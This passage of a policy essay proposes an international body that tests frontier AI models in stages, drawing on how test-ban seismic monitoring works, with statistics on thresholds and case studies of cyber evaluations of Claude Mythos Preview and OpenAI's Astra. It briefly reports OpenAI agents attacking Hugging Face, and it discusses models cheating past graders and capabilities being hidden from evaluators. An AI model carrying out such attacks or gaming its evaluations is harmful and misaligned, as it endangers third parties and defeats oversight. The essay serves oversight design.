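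As at the IDC, the States would judge what the findings mean. The body would report that a model completed a simulated attack in 30 of 100 runs under stated conditions, and governments would decide whether that is acceptable. Reporting is harder to separate from judgment here than in test-ban monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an AI inspector has to ask whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector can ask whether a substance is present. Choosing the 200 tests already involves a view on which abilities matter, so the States would have to agree on the tests beforehand.

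### Fixed issue times and a low bar

The IDC issues its automatic lists on schedule, whether or not they contain anything suspicious. A fixed schedule would also work well for AI test results, because nobody would have to decide whether a finding was serious enough to release, and a developer would have no such decision to influence. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations make a similar request in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that companies should let evaluators publish their findings, subject only to a time-limited redaction process.

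However, a schedule doesn't ensure that a developer will hand over a model. Seismic data reaches Vienna whether or not anyone wants it to, but the evaluation body's schedule starts only when it receives the model. The first list must also name every test that the software could not finish, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a failure by the model.

The low early bar carries over too, as long as a flag has cheap consequences. Suppose that a model can carry out a certain attack in one run out of ten. The chance of at least one success in ten runs is:

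1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the body requires three successes before it flags a test, that chance drops to 7%. One success is the better rule for the first list, but it produces more false flags. If the grader wrongly passes one run in 400, a test of an ability that the model lacks has a 2.5% chance of being flagged, or about five false flags in 200 such tests. Requiring three successes would remove nearly all of them.

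Statistics can show the consequences of each threshold but can't determine which one to use. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Participating States would have to make the same kind of judgement about AI flags.

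### Letting the first list direct further runs

At the IDC, an entry in SEL1 prompts requests for data from auxiliary stations. An AI testing body could similarly use its first list to choose which tests to run more times. Running each of the 200 tests 100 times would take 20,000 runs. If the body first ran every test ten times and ten tests produced flags, running only those tests another 90 times would bring the total to 2,900 runs.

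The weakness is also the same, since an ability that the first runs missed would not be tested further. The body could reduce this risk by also giving 90 more runs to each of ten randomly chosen unflagged tests, which would bring the total to 3,800 runs.

Some tests need a higher limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of more repetitions. Britain's AI Security Institute caps the tasks in one of its cyber test suites at 2.5 million tokens. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it. A body that recorded only the capped result would have underestimated the model, so the follow-up should include tests that a model nearly completed before it ran out of tokens.

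The software flags a test because its first ten runs went well, and some of those runs will have gone well by luck. Combining the first ten with the 90 later runs would therefore overstate the success rate on average. The body should calculate the rate from the 90 later runs alone and list the first ten separately. The IDC avoids a related problem by giving auxiliary recordings no weight when it decides whether an event qualifies.

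### Review and raw records

Two people should examine each flag without seeing each other's conclusions, which is stricter than the IDC's routine. They would check whether the task was sound, the grade was right and the model reached the result by permitted means. They could not read everything. If only 1% of a run of 100 million tokens is new text, that is still about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Reviewers would have to rely on AI agents to find the relevant passages, and if an agent missed a kind of cheating, the reviewers would have no reason to look for it.

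The search for misses needs different tools from those that produced the first list, because a second grader based on the same language model would probably overlook many of the same things. People could also try to improve the evaluated model's performance on tests it failed, for example by giving it better tools.

Of the IDC's practices, giving all parties the raw records is the least suited to AI evaluation. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on geoengineering, notes that most comparable international arrangements check figures that countries report about themselves, while the IMS detects explosions directly and every signatory receives the full data stream. A testing body that ran the models itself would also produce direct evidence. But unlike a seismic recording of an earthquake, which is harmless, the transcript of a successful cyberattack can serve as instructions for repeating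 it. Transcripts also contain the test tasks, which would become useless if developers trained on them.

A State could instead send its own experts to read the transcripts on the body's computers, or ask the body to re-analyse a result by a method the State chooses. The test-ban treaty's Protocol already provides for requests for such re-analysis. Daley suggests that a panel that all sides trust could handle sensitive assessments, releasing the conclusions and the range of uncertainty while protecting the methods. States would have to trust the panel, whereas a signatory of the test-ban treaty can check the IDC's work for itself.

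### If the first list were as accurate as SEL3

If a first list of AI results had SEL3's precision of 50% and recall of 83%, reviewers would confirm 50 of every 100 flags and add about ten findings that the software had missed.

With ten flags per model, those 100 flags would come from ten models and 2,000 test results. The ten missed findings would be among the 1,900 unflagged results, or one in 190. Reviewers who picked unflagged results at random would have to examine about 490, with ten transcripts each, for a 95% chance of including at least one missed finding. Random checks can show roughly how often the software misses something, but finding most of the misses takes a directed search.

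There is no reason to expect AI tests to have SEL3's rates. Precision would change even if the software stayed the same, because it depends on how many real findings there are. In the example, 60 of the 2,000 results are real findings, and the software wrongly flags 50 of the other 1,940. If the next ten models produced only 20 real findings, the software would correctly flag about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 51 other results, so precision would fall from 50% to about 25%.

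The body must therefore measure its own rates separately for cyber, biological and other kinds of test before any government acts on a flag. It could run the whole sequence on models that are already public, where a delay or a false flag would do little damage. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that countries can test monitoring methods together before they have a political agreement. He adds that work on AI can't take the two decades that the group took and would need short cycles of testing and revision.

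### Claude Mythos Preview: three successes in ten

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model had to carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

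In a staged system, this result would have gone straight onto the first list. Three genuine successes are enough to show that the model can sometimes complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would have only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and a model with a 65% rate would have about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

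If another 100 runs produced 30 successes, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to about 21–40%. The difference matters for judging the threat from an attacker who can keep trying:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate p | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 7% (low end, 10 runs) | 42 |
| 21% (low end, 100 runs) | 13 |
| 40% (high end, 100 runs) | 6 |
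| 65% (high end, 10 runs) | 3 |

The institute warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it can't say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. More runs on these networks would not show whether it could attack a real company. Every release should state these test conditions next to the score.

The same tests show why failures need explaining too. The model could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

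In May, the institute reported on a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the body had treated these runs as a check on the earlier ones, it would have reported that the success rate had doubled on review, even though the institute had tested a different version.

The newer version's 6 successes alone do not prove that it was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good and had 9 successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower strengthens the case for a real improvement. Readers can make these comparisons only if each result is tied to one version, so a new checkpoint should start again on the first list, under its own entry.

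### Acting before confirmation: OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI has already restricted work on a model because of a preliminary finding. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments.

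A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Waiting for confirmation could have left a dangerous model in use inside the company without those safeguards.

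OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It also stopped some training for two weeks, but that pause can't be attributed to the early finding alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the finding and a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down.

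On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs scripts in the Chrome browser, and Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model. Experts also directed Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

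This sequence closely resembles the proposed stages. An early result prompted precautions and more tests, and experts helped confirm it. The main difference is that OpenAI built the model, ran the tests, set the threshold and chose when to announce the result. Neither announcement identifies the exact version OpenAI tested, so outsiders can't tell whether the model changed in between. Because this flag turned out to be right, the case doesn't show how often such flags are wrong.

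One of OpenAI's internal rules would be useful for staging. If its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the software alerts several teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is better than waiting for confirmation when a danger could spread within hours. For a planned product release, where a mistaken pause would do more harm and the danger is less immediate, a few days of follow-up runs should come before any pause.

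### Objections

An entry in SEL1 gives only a place and a time, and most of the real events behind such entries are earthquakes. An entry in an AI list names a developer, so even a cautious label may look like an accusation. Removing the name would hardly help, because only a few companies build the most capable models and readers could often guess which company had just submitted a model. Listing all 200 tests in the same format for every model would help more, since a flag would then be a routine entry that nobody had chosen to publish. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see an advantage in automatic triggers because governments have been unwilling to request inspections of a country with a powerful protector, and with an automatic system nobody has to make the accusation. The developer could still suffer if half of the flags are false, which is a good reason to keep the first two lists confidential.

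Because several governments receive the confidential lists, the body should assume that some will leak. A leaked flag could move a company's share price or start a political dispute before anyone had checked it. The body can limit this damage by preparing a short public explanation of what a preliminary flag means and how many earlier ones the reviewers rejected. A leaked transcript is more dangerous. While working on the V8 test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when it published its results. If an international body had circulated that transcript, every recipient would have had a working attack before a repair existed. The early lists should therefore contain only test names, counts and conditions, and the transcripts should stay on the body's computers. Some States will rightly object that they can't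 verify a flag from that information.

A developer could also change the model after a bad first result, either to remove the dangerous ability or to hide it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers make a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint, and to the software around it, with at least one independent body. The developer would compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's files and deposit it with the body. Changing the files would change the fingerprint, but nobody could reconstruct the model from it. The body could then confirm before each stage that it had the same files. This works only if the body runs the files itself. If it reaches the model through the developer's own servers, it can't easily tell which version it is testing. Developers also have good reasons to improve a model during the 28 days, so the States could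 agree that a flag also applies to later versions until the body has tested them. That would prevent a small update from canceling a precaution.

Repeated runs of an AI test are less independent than seismic stations, which is a deeper problem for the comparison with the IDC. When three stations record an earthquake, each has its own instrument and local noise, although all three depend on the same travel-time tables and software. A hundred runs of one AI test share the same task, grader and harness, so a single flaw can affect them all. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 to over 270 hours, came from one set of runs. More runs would have narrowed the interval around each estimate without showing which was right.

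A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information overlaps when several runs use the same task:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a task, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten tasks, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval of 21–40% for 30 successes in 100 runs of The Last Ones is correct for that one simulation, but would be far too narrow for company networks in general.

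To address this, the reviewers would adapt the three-station rule, confirming a general ability only if it appeared in at least two tests built by different teams, preferably with different harnesses. If it appeared in only one test, they would confirm it for that test only. But varying the conditions makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluating whole systems and groups of agents adds many more sources of variance.

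Finally, the body may not find enough reviewers. If 100 flags each need two reviewers for eight hours, the reviews will take 1,600 hours of work. One person can work about 120 hours between day 7 and day 28, so the body would need 14 reviewers if all the flags arrived together, not counting the search for misses. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. National institutes could lend staff for busy periods, and reviewers could begin with the flags that have led to precautions. A higher threshold for the first list would also reduce the work, but the list would miss more weak signs of a real ability. If the reviewers still fall behind, the report should come out on day 28 with the unfinished entries marked as awaiting review.
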